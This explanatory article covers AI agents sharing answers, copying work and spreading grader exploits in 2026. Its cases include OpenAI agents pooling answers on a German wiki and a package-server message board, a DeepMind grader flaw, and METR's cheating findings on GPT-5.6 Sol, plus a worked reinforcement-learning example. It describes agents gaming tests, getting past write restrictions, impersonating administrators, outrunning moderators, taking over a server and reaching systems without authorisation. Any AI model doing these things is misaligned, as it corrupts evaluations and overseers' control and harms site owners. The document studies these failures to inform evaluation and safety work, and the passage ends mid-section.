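# AI agents that share answers or copy each other's work to complete tasks

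## What answer sharing between agents is, and how it differs from other reward hacking

In June 2026, AI agents were answering timed sets of questions about US statistics. One documented case allowed 65 seconds for each question after the first. Other agents had already answered many of the same questions and posted results on a little-used German wiki, where an agent could read an answer and submit it.

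Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors documented the episode that September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The episode is an example of answer sharing, in which AI agents pass each other answers or partial results for tasks each should have solved alone. The best-documented cases of this and of closely related behaviour date from 2026. They involve thousands of OpenAI agents, on the wiki and on a package server (a machine that stores software components for download), and one hundred Google DeepMind agents proving theorems. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

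### Runs, scorers and rewards

Here, an agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from when it receives its instructions until it submits its work or is cut off. At the end, a scorer, which can be a short program or another model, marks the submission as a pass or a fail.

How the score is used depends on why the developer set the task. In an evaluation, people average the passes over many runs and treat the result as a measure of what the model can do. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, which the training procedure uses to make whatever the model did in high-scoring runs more likely in later ones. The procedure uses only the score, so if an agent scored well by finding a page with the answer on it, training strengthens looking for such pages, just as it would strengthen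 good reasoning that led to a high score.

Developers start runs in large batches, often with many copies of one model at the same time. They usually rely on the runs being isolated, meaning that no run can read from or write to another. Agents can share answers only if that isolation has a gap.

Reward hacking is the older and broader problem of a model getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in a November 2025 note why evaluators now have to worry about it more. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on complex work such as software development, and models may learn to reward hack during that training. Agents that can run code or reach the internet also have many unplanned ways to reach a solution.

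### Answers, copies and exploits

Agents can profit from one another's work in three ways, and the remedies differ enough that it pays to keep the three apart.

*Answer sharing* covers fragments as well as full answers. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post on the wiki logs by the technology company noze, reproduces a message in which one agent asked any others on the same workforce task which US state came next. The agent listed the states so far (Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan, West Virginia) and asked agents further ahead to add the later ones. An agent that knows the next state early can look up the figure before the timer starts, even though the state's name is not itself an answer. The request made sense only because of duplicate tasks, which are identical tasks given to more than one agent.

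*Copying* means submitting or adapting work that another agent or a person has already done, with or without their knowledge, instead of solving the task. NIST mentions SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair bugs in real software projects. Its users caught agents searching a project's version history for information about how the human programmers later changed the code.

In *exploit sharing*, agents pass on a way to make the scorer accept work that does not solve the task. Clark relates that in the Google DeepMind experiment, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and others learned of it from a shared library that stored every accepted submission.

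Answer sharing and copying overlap, since an agent that submits a posted answer has also copied it. Answer sharing requires an agent to put the answer where others can find it, whereas an agent can copy work that no one offered.

### What other agents add to the problem

A model can cheat without help from other agents. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its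 intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

The estimate then depended almost entirely on bookkeeping. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Throwing them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and it adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can itself move the rate of cheating. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

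A single model can invalidate a measurement on its own. Answer sharing between agents is a different problem, partly because of what the agents submit but more because it connects their runs.

Answer sharing differs from the kind of reward hacking in which a worthless submission gets past a faulty check. An answer from the wiki may be correct, and the scorer that passes it works as designed, so a stricter scorer wouldn't help. The mistake is assuming that the agent that submitted the answer did the work. A single agent can also break this assumption, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer.

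A bigger difference is how far knowledge of a loophole can spread. When runs are isolated, each one has to find the loophole for itself. Training can make them more likely to find it, but that takes many rewarded runs. When agents can communicate, one discovery is enough. The DeepMind agents still had 34 of their 71 problems open when one of them found the flaw in the grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group got credit for all 34. A loophole that one agent in a thousand would find looks negligible in a test of isolated agents, but it can decide the whole result if that agent tells the rest.

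When agents share answers, their scores also stop being independent. If a hundred isolated runs answer a question correctly, the developer has a hundred pieces of evidence that the model can answer it, but if one run worked out the answer and the other ninety-nine read it, the developer has only one. Any margin of error that assumes separate attempts will then be too narrow. METR could judge each run separately, failing those with cheating and keeping the rest. Shared answers are harder to clean up, because an agent that does the original work and then posts it has a valid score of its own but invalidates the scores of the agents that read the post.

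The oddest difference is that some agents spend effort helping others. noze quotes an agent signing itself SectorAgentFeb16OAI, which had concluded that its session would end as soon as it answered the fifth question. It told other agents to post the result to the wiki first and only "THEN answer within 13s". Posting first uses part of a very short window, and an agent whose session is about to end gets nothing in return. A model doing whatever raises its own score would have reason to ask for answers, but that motive doesn't easily explain giving them away at the last moment.

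noze argues that agents share answers not out of generosity but because they learned from human text, which is full of people cooperating, and because copies of the same model tend to make the same move when they meet the same problem. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay by Anderson mostly about the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, offers a different explanation. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its models to work under another agent's direction played an important part in making them defer to other agents. Anderson also notes that the agents in the July case seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, which fits self-interest. The motive of the agents on the wiki remains unsettled, because the collusion.wiki data contain their posts but not their chains of thought, the reasoning text that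 a model writes as it works, which might show a motive.

Exploit sharing is mostly ordinary reward hacking that spreads between agents. The scorer accepts a submission that does not solve the task. If the developer fixes the scorer, the shared method stops working for every agent at once, but the same fix does not stop answer sharing. Exploit sharing still belongs with the other two forms because it spreads through the same channels. For example, agents can post both answers and exploits on a message board, meaning any place where agents leave text that other agents read.

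### When working together is the task

Many agents are supposed to share results. Developers train models to act as subagents, which take parts of a large task from an orchestrating agent and return what they find. A subagent that builds on another's results has done nothing wrong. Anderson distinguishes this from what he calls unsanctioned coordination, where agents collude in settings that call for independent work. He expects developers to struggle to get the benefits of sanctioned coordination without encouraging collusion.

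Whether agents have permission to communicate doesn't determine whether they are collaborating or cheating. In the DeepMind experiment, the designers deliberately gave the agents a public bulletin board, private messages and the shared library. The agents were allowed to talk but not to spread the flaw in the grader, and the instructions had forbidden any attempt to bypass verification.

The wiki case is hard to classify by whether the agents broke an explicit rule, because the task contained no instruction about other agents or a shared channel, according to noze. collusion.wiki uses "collude" to mean that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend. Its evidence for what the developers intended is that they had blocked writing to the internet. That is decent evidence, but the agents' scores would have been no better a measure of what each could do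 alone if OpenAI had forgotten the block.

NIST treats cheating in evaluations as a measurement problem, which seems the right place to start. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the solution breaks no explicit rule and whether or not the model understood that it was unwelcome. Such a solution can mean that the test no longer measures what people think it measures. It also distorts comparisons, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions looks worse than one that doesn't. METR defines cheating more narrowly, as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. That definition is easier to apply to a transcript, but it could miss an agent that reads another agent's answer where nobody had thought to forbid it.

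NIST's position implies a simple test. A score is acceptable if the designer, knowing how it was produced, would still treat it as evidence of what they set out to measure. A team of subagents passes as long as the designer reads the score as the team's and not any one member's. An agent that took its bug fix from the version history fails, no matter how good the fix is. In training, there may be nobody reading the score, so the test applies to the reward, which should go to runs that show the skill the designer wanted to strengthen.

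Answers copied from the wiki are hard to judge. The task was to look things up on the web, and the wiki is on the web, so an agent that found its answer there had literally done what the task required. Whether that answer should count depends on why the questions were spaced out. The collusion.wiki researchers suggest that the developers may have left long gaps between questions so that agents would gather material they might need and could answer the next question at once. If so, an answer copied from another agent's post is no evidence of preparation, and the score doesn't measure what the developers intended. But this is a guess about the developers' purpose, and the researchers don't know whether the tasks were for training or testing.

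Some results are also only partly valid. An agent that learned the next state from the wiki and then found the number itself has shown that it can find numbers, but not that it would have been ready for the question without being told.

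## The German wiki: agents pooling answers to timed look-up questions, May to June 2026

The agents' task alternated long waits with very short deadlines, and this timing explains most of what they wrote to one another on the wiki.

### How the task worked

A run usually had five questions, labelled R1 to R5, and the agent had to look up a figure on the web to answer each one. It had plenty of time for the first question, 15 minutes and 44 seconds in an example on collusion.wiki. A period of "downtime" followed, for instance 43 minutes and 30 seconds, when the agent could think, search the web and run experiments but did not know what the next question would be. From the second question on, it had very little time to answer, such as 65 seconds.

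*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026), a study of the wiki's public record, describes a new variation on the first question in each round, with a cooldown between rounds. The agents didn't necessarily know which part of the question would change. One agent's first question was about tobacco use in the United States in 1990, and for all it knew, the second might change only the year or only the country. An agent working alone could only prepare by saving figures for as many years and places as it could find and hoping that the right one was among them.

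If the agent learns the second question at the start of the downtime, it has more than 44 minutes to find the number instead of 65 seconds. If it also learns the answer, it only has to submit it.

Nobody could have supplied either of these if each agent had had its own questions. But many agents had questions that others had already answered, and the runs were not in step. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* gives the typical case: a run already on its fourth question would record the earlier questions and its own answers, which gave a run still on its second time to get ready. OpenAI had in effect given many students the same exam at slightly different hours. (Varying the questions is an obvious remedy, though it has costs of its own.)

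### From lists of links to pooled answers

Agents made their first attempts on 11 May, when they tried to edit a public test wiki. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) also dates test edits on another wiki's practice page to that day. On 24 May, agents first wrote successfully to DSEWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki), a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had let the agents read the web but not write to it, but they found ways around the restriction and shared them.

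At this stage the agents mostly posted lists of links useful for their tasks. Such a list saves time, but an agent using it still had to find the answer itself. According to Willison, a human moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and removed them as spam.

The number of edits jumped on 16 June. Over the following week the agents made about 13,000, more than one a minute day and night, on a site that had been getting two a year. They were now writing to each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. They tried especially hard to find out which questions were coming, as the timing of the task would suggest.

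Agents needed a way to find the right page among 13,000 edits, but the wiki had no editorial index. Its only listing of the whole site was a page of recent changes, newest first. The agents still sorted the material to some extent. Task pages held questions and answers, and notice boards held links and workarounds. Some page names also described their contents. For example, ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive includes the statistics site (Data USA) and the subject (construction wages).

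At least one agent used the wiki as storage. It compressed parts of IPEDS, a large US dataset on colleges and universities, and spread them over several pages named OAIIPEDSMay16Map0, Map1 and so on. This makes sense if the next question might be about any of thousands of colleges. It is also a milder form of sharing than posting an answer, because a reader still had to find the right figure. If the developers wanted agents to gather material during the downtime, this agent did so, but it also made the material available to everyone else.

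Other agents tried to predict the coming questions instead of waiting for someone to report them. Software that puts questions in random order normally uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who recovers the seed can compute the rest of the sequence. noze describes agents trying to do this but does not say that they succeeded.

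One agent, which called itself OpenAIResearchApr23, tried to measure how long its session would last. It started a program that contacted an outside counter about every second and a half, so the count would stop when OpenAI's system shut the session down. The agent mentioned "R6" in its announcement, so it was apparently checking whether a sixth question could still arrive. It later posted a correction because the program had started late and two of the clocks it could use ran at different speeds. Sharing these measurements was useful only if other agents were going to face the same timetable.

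Meanwhile, a human moderator was trying to clean up the site by deleting pages in alphabetical order. By 19 June an agent had noticed the pattern. It posted a warning and made a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last. In *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, the German news agency dpa-AFX cites the researchers as saying that the agents wrote new posts faster than the administrator could remove the old ones, and that some of them posed as an administrator, using an account with a nearly identical name.

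The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, after edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. It resumed only once, on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

### How the agents ended up on the same site

The runs had no shared memory, so it is not obvious how thousands of them came to use one forgotten wiki.

noze explains it with the idea of a focal point, from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two strangers who have to meet in a city, but can't contact each other, will each go to the place that they expect the other to find obvious. Copies of one model should be unusually good at this, since whatever seems obvious to one copy is likely to seem obvious to the rest.

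Willison suggests instead that the agents may have learned to use the wiki during training. Runs that used the wiki and scored well would have made later runs more likely to go there, until agents went to the site without having to find it first. He presents this as a guess that OpenAI could confirm.

How the researchers found the wiki is some evidence for the focal point explanation. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what kinds of site agents like these might be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the second example it named was the software from which the German wiki's software descends. So a model from another company, with no experience of OpenAI's task, suggested nearly the same kind of site. But this explains only the type of wiki. Willison's suggestion better explains why so much of the traffic went to this particular one.

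Not all the agents settled on one site. By 10 September the researchers had added ten more websites to their report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Swarmchasers, a volunteer group, said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a few posts, much of the activity has not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company ran the agents.

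### One exchange, from question to reuse

The request for the next US state, an example of the pooling, came from an agent working on a task about the education and health care workforce (sectors 61 and 62 in the standard US industry codes) from 2015 to 2020. The figures were on Data USA, and the state changed from one question to the next.

The agent already had four states. If the first question was about Massachusetts, the first state on the agent's list, then the missing state was the subject of the fifth question, which is normally the last.

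That one is the hardest to get because an agent learned the fifth state only when the question arrived, with the clock already running and the session about to end. SectorAgentFeb16OAI was dealing with this problem when it advised posting before answering. Its message refers to a post labelled "STATE5-XX", presumably a template with XX standing for the state's abbreviation. The two messages may belong to different versions of the task, but SectorAgentFeb16OAI's advice offers a way to meet the request in the other message.

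An agent on a duplicate of the task could then open the page during its own downtime, learn which state the fifth question would ask about, and look up the figure on Data USA with most of an hour to spare. If the earlier agent had also posted the figure, the later one could skip the look-up.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps. The requests and posts are public, but the evidence of reading comes from the server's records. These show that a page usually received read requests within minutes of an edit, from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June, more than twenty for every post in the whole episode. The agents therefore apparently read far more than they wrote, although some of the requests may only have been agents checking that their own posts had gone through.

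Agents submitted their answers and were scored inside OpenAI's systems. There are no published figures for how many copied answers they submitted, how many of those were correct or how many earned credit. The posts support collusion.wiki's conclusion that the wiki allowed agents "to use the work of others to cheat on their task", but they aren't enough to estimate how much the cheating raised scores.

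Some copied answers may have failed. The agent asking about states also asked others to say if their sequence differed, so it did not assume that everyone had the same questions. Another agent, OpenAIResearchMar23Smoking, asked for the "visual vintage" as well as the next parameters and the timing. This seems to mean the edition of the data behind a chart, and a figure from the wrong edition could be wrong even if the agent that posted it had made no mistake. Still, using the wiki carried little risk, because an agent that had prepared for the wrong state was hardly worse off than one that had not prepared for any particular state.

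It also isn't clear whether the agents were being tested or trained. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* calls the task a test and attributes the agents to OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure, whereas Willison assumes they were in training. The collusion.wiki researchers don't know which it was, so the copied answers may only have made a measurement unreliable, or they may also have influenced the model's training.

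### Why the counts differ

The usual figure for the size of the episode, about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, covers all the wikis the researchers had examined when they published. They give about 17,000 edits for DSEWiki alone, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) uses that number. Reuters, which reported the story first, gave more than 15,000 for the same wiki. dpa-AFX attributes all 18,000 to DSEWiki, apparently conflating the two totals.

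The published data give different totals. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of the files, counts 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages and 3,103 labelled agents. Part of the difference is probably because the wikis didn't keep every edit. DSEWiki saves edits of more than 64 characters and a second wiki, Fractal, saves those of more than 100, so a short post on a page that was later deleted may be permanently lost. The researchers also left out human activity, except for moderators deleting the agents' posts.

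Each agent chose its own name, usually from the subject of its task and a date, as in OAIResearchMar26. An agent could take a second name, and two agents could choose the same one, so counting names doesn't give the number of runs. The dates in the names don't show when the agents ran, because each agent had apparently been told a different, randomly chosen date.

The 18,000 posts include test edits, link lists, warnings and backups as well as shared answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* excludes agents that never wrote on a task page, most of them part of a swarm that posted links on 18 June. The total is a fair measure of how much the agents wrote, but it gives little indication of how often one agent got an answer from another.

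### How the researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

Von Arx runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Byrd is a former trader who now researches AI. They told Reuters that they found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents on the internet. They then had to work out from the outside whose agents these were.

The names were the weakest evidence that the models were OpenAI's, since any program can sign itself OpenAIResearcher. The network addresses were better evidence, as 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, the cloud service where OpenAI trains and runs many of its models. Azure has many other customers, but the read requests that followed the edits came from OpenAI's own fetching tool, which is harder to explain if the models belonged to someone else.

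A customer could still have been running OpenAI's models on rented machines, but collusion.wiki gives several reasons to doubt this. Running thousands of agents for six weeks would have cost an outside company a lot for no evident purpose, and the researchers could not find the questions in any public test. The agents also tried things on the wiki, such as impersonating an administrator, that OpenAI's safeguards for outside users would probably have blocked at least in part. These arguments rest on what is likely, and most of them might not hold for a determined customer.

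Starting on 21 June, 13 new addresses associated with OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters opened the agents' pages in a pattern that looked like human browsing. Another 42 addresses behaved in much the same way. The agents stopped on 22 June. On 26 June, when there was nothing new to read, 33 employee addresses visited the wiki. Their visits that day made up 30% of the page views that the researchers attribute to OpenAI staff.

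The researchers infer that OpenAI found the activity and shut it down. That is the natural inference, but the batch of runs could also have ended for an unrelated reason. The later visits suggest that a fair number of people at the company had heard about the activity by then.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI did not disclose the episode until others had. Reuters published its story on 4 September, alongside the researchers' report. It cited people familiar with the matter who said that officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier but kept it quiet while dealing with the fallout from the July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters also reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

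In the company's first response, a spokesperson told Reuters that it was false to say the legal team had discouraged an investigation. The spokesperson also said that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

A day later OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident, where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement, in which OpenAI explains why it had stayed silent. Until then it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend, mostly as a matter for research publications. It considered the wiki similar to early examples it had already published of agents using the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework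 in the coming weeks.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but did not comment on the researchers' details, according to dpa-AFX. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the silence a cover-up. His strongest evidence is a letter that OpenAI sent to Congress on 31 August, four days before the story broke. He says OpenAI left out the wiki even though one of the questions it was answering plainly covered such events. Fortune (2026) reports that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Willison finds the idea of a cover-up baffling because the evidence was on public websites. That would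 have made a cover-up foolish, but OpenAI may still have attempted one.

The dates leave some doubt about who knew what. The visits to the wiki began in June, almost eleven weeks before the story, while Reuters' "weeks ago" refers to officials and gives no date. Engineers may have treated the runs as a technical fault and stopped them long before anyone senior thought the episode should be disclosed.

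OpenAI's claim that the wiki was similar to cases it had already described is partly fair. Even Mowshowitz grants that later events showed every capability the wiki did. But "using the internet in unintended ways" describes the agents' writing to outside sites better than their pooling of answers, which is what an outside reader of OpenAI's test results would most have wanted to know about. Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That is hard to assess, because the attack happened even though OpenAI's own staff had seen the wiki weeks earlier.

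The framework was still only a promise when Axios published its report on 10 September. OpenAI's later updates have been about its agents' conduct in general. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, after a further incident on 20 September, the company said it had notified dozens of outside organisations whose systems its agents had affected, and that its review would take several months. In one case the company described, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, during the wiki's busiest week. OpenAI did not identify that incident until 11 August.

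In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents linked to OpenAI had also made unauthorised edits to articles there. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's head of product and technology, said the edits were only tests and never became visible to readers. The agents had also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool, and had sent millions of automated queries that may have contributed to an outage in May. Nothing in her account indicates that they were exchanging answers.

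## How the habit formed in training: OpenAI's research runs of May to July 2026

While some of OpenAI's agents were filling the German wiki, others were building a message board inside the company, on a server meant only to supply software packages. Unlike with the wiki, OpenAI has published some of these agents' reasoning and some of what their training rewarded. Two of its researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the episode at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Most of this material concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, but in it OpenAI traces the board to reinforcement learning in May.

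The account of training relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's limits on their investigation among the main criticisms.

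### One server for all the isolated runs

OpenAI means most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, in training and in evaluations alike. For a fraction of tasks it switches on "multi-agent" features. An agent can then start a few subagents and exchange messages with them through a collaboration tool. So in some runs a model learns that talking to other agents is part of the job, and in most others it has no tool for doing so. (What OpenAI calls a "training run" is a whole training experiment, made up of a very large number of runs in the sense of single attempts at a task.)

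Each run gets its own container, a sealed-off virtual computer with a command line and any other tools the task needs. Some tasks don't include internet access, but agents may still have to install software, so OpenAI let the containers fetch packages from a server it ran itself using JFrog's Artifactory software.

OpenAI gave the agents shared login credentials that let them read and write files on this server, so an agent could leave a note there without using an exploit. Each agent's container belonged to a single run, but all the runs used the same server, and a file saved there during one run could remain after that run ended.

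### From a missing file to a message board

Two faulty tasks led to the board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, takes his dates from the video of the Black Hat talk and begins on 7 May, when OpenAI started training an experimental model. The next day, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive, which it could not open. OpenAI had accidentally set an impossible task, one that an agent cannot complete in the way the instructions require. The agent kept trying for a long time. It failed to get the files through the package server, but left a file there while trying.

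OpenAI's table of events lists an agent writing a file to the server on 20 April, before the file that accounts of the episode usually begin with.

On 12 May an agent in another experiment needed a protein database file but could not reach it. This is apparently the task for which the team "accidentally forgot to upload the file", as Wallace says in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). The agent guessed that another agent, in a different environment, might have the file. It thought a note would probably not work but left one anyway: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI counts this as the first post on the board.

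A day later another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. The first agent had been right that others were working on something similar, but they were missing the file too. The second agent had web access. It searched by file name and by protein sequence, then tried Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, because it suspected the task came from there. Meanwhile other agents exploring the package server found notes of this kind and began to add their own.

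In the early notes, agents asked for files and information. By late June they were also posting commands, the results of running them, and credentials. They had already found server flaws that gave them internet access and eventually control of the server, and they shared these discoveries on the same board.

OpenAI has published few posts from this period. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' activity. The clearest picture of answer sharing in training is an example that OpenAI made up but calls highly representative. In it, an agent signing itself agent-07 gives 42 as the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. Agents left messages like this on a shared index page. The example closely resembles the requests on the German wiki, and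 OpenAI published it nine days before Reuters broke the wiki story. It is unclear whether OpenAI based the example on the wiki.

The board also outlasted the models that started it. According to Willison's timeline, on 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model that could read what earlier models had left on the server. This appears to be the unreleased internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1, which was behind most of the July activity. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this model exploited a flaw in the server on 26 May, more than two weeks before its training seems to have begun. OpenAI was training several experimental models in those months, so Axios may have confused two of them.

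If the June date is right, the internal research model's agents had an easier start than the agents in May, because they could find requests and replies already on the package server. In May, one agent had to come up with the idea of asking strangers for help there.

Forlini writes in her article that OpenAI's researchers set the impossible tasks on purpose, but OpenAI says in its report that those of May were unintended. Forlini also describes the agents as copies that one model had started to help it, while OpenAI says they belonged to separate runs. If one agent had started the others, the team would only have been doing what OpenAI trains its models to do.

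### The outage and the rebuild

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

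Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. The next day, responders found signs that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and new runs no longer received the shared login. OpenAI resumed its evaluations of hacking skills on 7 July.

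The rebuild repaired a compromised server and, as a side effect, cleared the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the board or of what communication between the agents meant. Forlini's account differs, saying that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down. The model that had trained with access to a message board was still in use after the rebuild.

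On 8 July, about two and a half days after the rebuilt server came online, agents running the internal research model found another way to leave messages on it. The old posts were gone, so the agents could not have learned the practice from them. OpenAI points out that these agents had trained while the first board existed, which implies that the habit had survived in the model. A stuck agent could also have come up with the idea on its own, as one did on 12 May.

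Agents took three weeks to get from the first known file on the old server to the first message, but less than three days to start again on the new one, which suggests that they had learned the habit. The comparison is rough, though, because in July a very persistent model was working on very hard tasks.

### What the training rewarded

Some commentators say OpenAI inadvertently trained its models to cheat and to communicate. OpenAI's report confirms both, but the evidence on cheating is much more specific.

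In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw in this set-up, obtained the original and copied it into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, which OpenAI says reinforced the behaviour.

In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent changed it outside the interface and got its reward. OpenAI says that such rewards can reinforce further probing. When it later reviewed the agents' reasoning, it found that both cheating and probing had increased during training that contributed to the internal research model. Most of the cheating was simpler, such as finding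 an answer on a public website or in a project's version history.

OpenAI writes that agents in training learned "in rare cases" to communicate through improvised channels, even without the collaboration tool. This happened with several models, including the internal research model. Training then reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the July evaluations.

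OpenAI admits this clearly, but gives no example of an agent that read an answer on the board, submitted it and passed, and no figure for how often this happened. It also does not describe any reward for the messages themselves. More likely, it rewarded completed tasks, and training strengthened communication because some successful runs included it.

In one of OpenAI's experiments behind the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. If training had rewarded communication of every kind, the overall rate should have risen too. Training may have reinforced only the messages that carried something useful. Or the board may have filled up, so that later agents had more to exchange even if the model's inclinations had not changed. These two rates aren't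 enough to tell which explanation is right.

Exploring ways to cheat and using the board probably reinforced each other. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. So the agents that found it were inclined to use it, and anything they gained from it would also have reinforced the exploring.

Willison (2026) suspects the key to what went wrong is that this happened in training. Wiping a server does not remove what a model learned in training.

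### A worked example with eight runs

OpenAI has not published its reinforcement learning algorithm, so the following example may not match its actual training. The example uses group-relative rewards, a common approach in which several runs attempt the same task and the training procedure compares each run with the others.

The procedure computes an "advantage" for each run:

advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

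A positive advantage makes everything the agent did in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose an agent attempts a task in eight separate runs and can't solve it unaided in any of them, but an earlier agent has posted the answer on a message board. In two runs the agent reads the answer and passes, for a reward of 1, and in the other six it fails, for a reward of 0.

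The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each reader therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes looking at the board more likely and working without it less likely. The numbers change as reading spreads:

| Runs that read the answer | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each reader | Advantage of each other run |
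|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none left |

Training most strongly reinforces the first agent to find the board. As more agents read it, training mainly penalizes those that don't, and the last one still working alone receives a heavy penalty. Once all eight read, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) At that point training neither encourages nor discourages reading, so the habit stays.

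The result depends on the task being too hard to solve honestly. If three other runs had solved it, all five successful runs would have received the same advantage, +0.77, and training would have strengthened solving as well as reading. On an impossible task, only the runs that read can pass, so only they receive a positive advantage.

Group-relative training also creates, by design, the duplicate tasks that make answers worth sharing, since a group consists of runs on one task.

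The example does not explain why an agent would post an answer. Suppose one agent solves the task and the other seven in its group fail. Its advantage is +2.65. If it posts the answer and two others in the group pass as a result, its advantage falls to +1.29, because it is compared with the runs it helped. If only agents in other groups read the post, it does not change the poster's advantage.

Training can reinforce posting by accident because the update applies to the whole run. If an agent reads an answer, leaves a note and passes, it becomes more likely to leave notes as well as to read answers. But an agent that reads an answer and posts nothing does just as well.

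### Why agents answer each other

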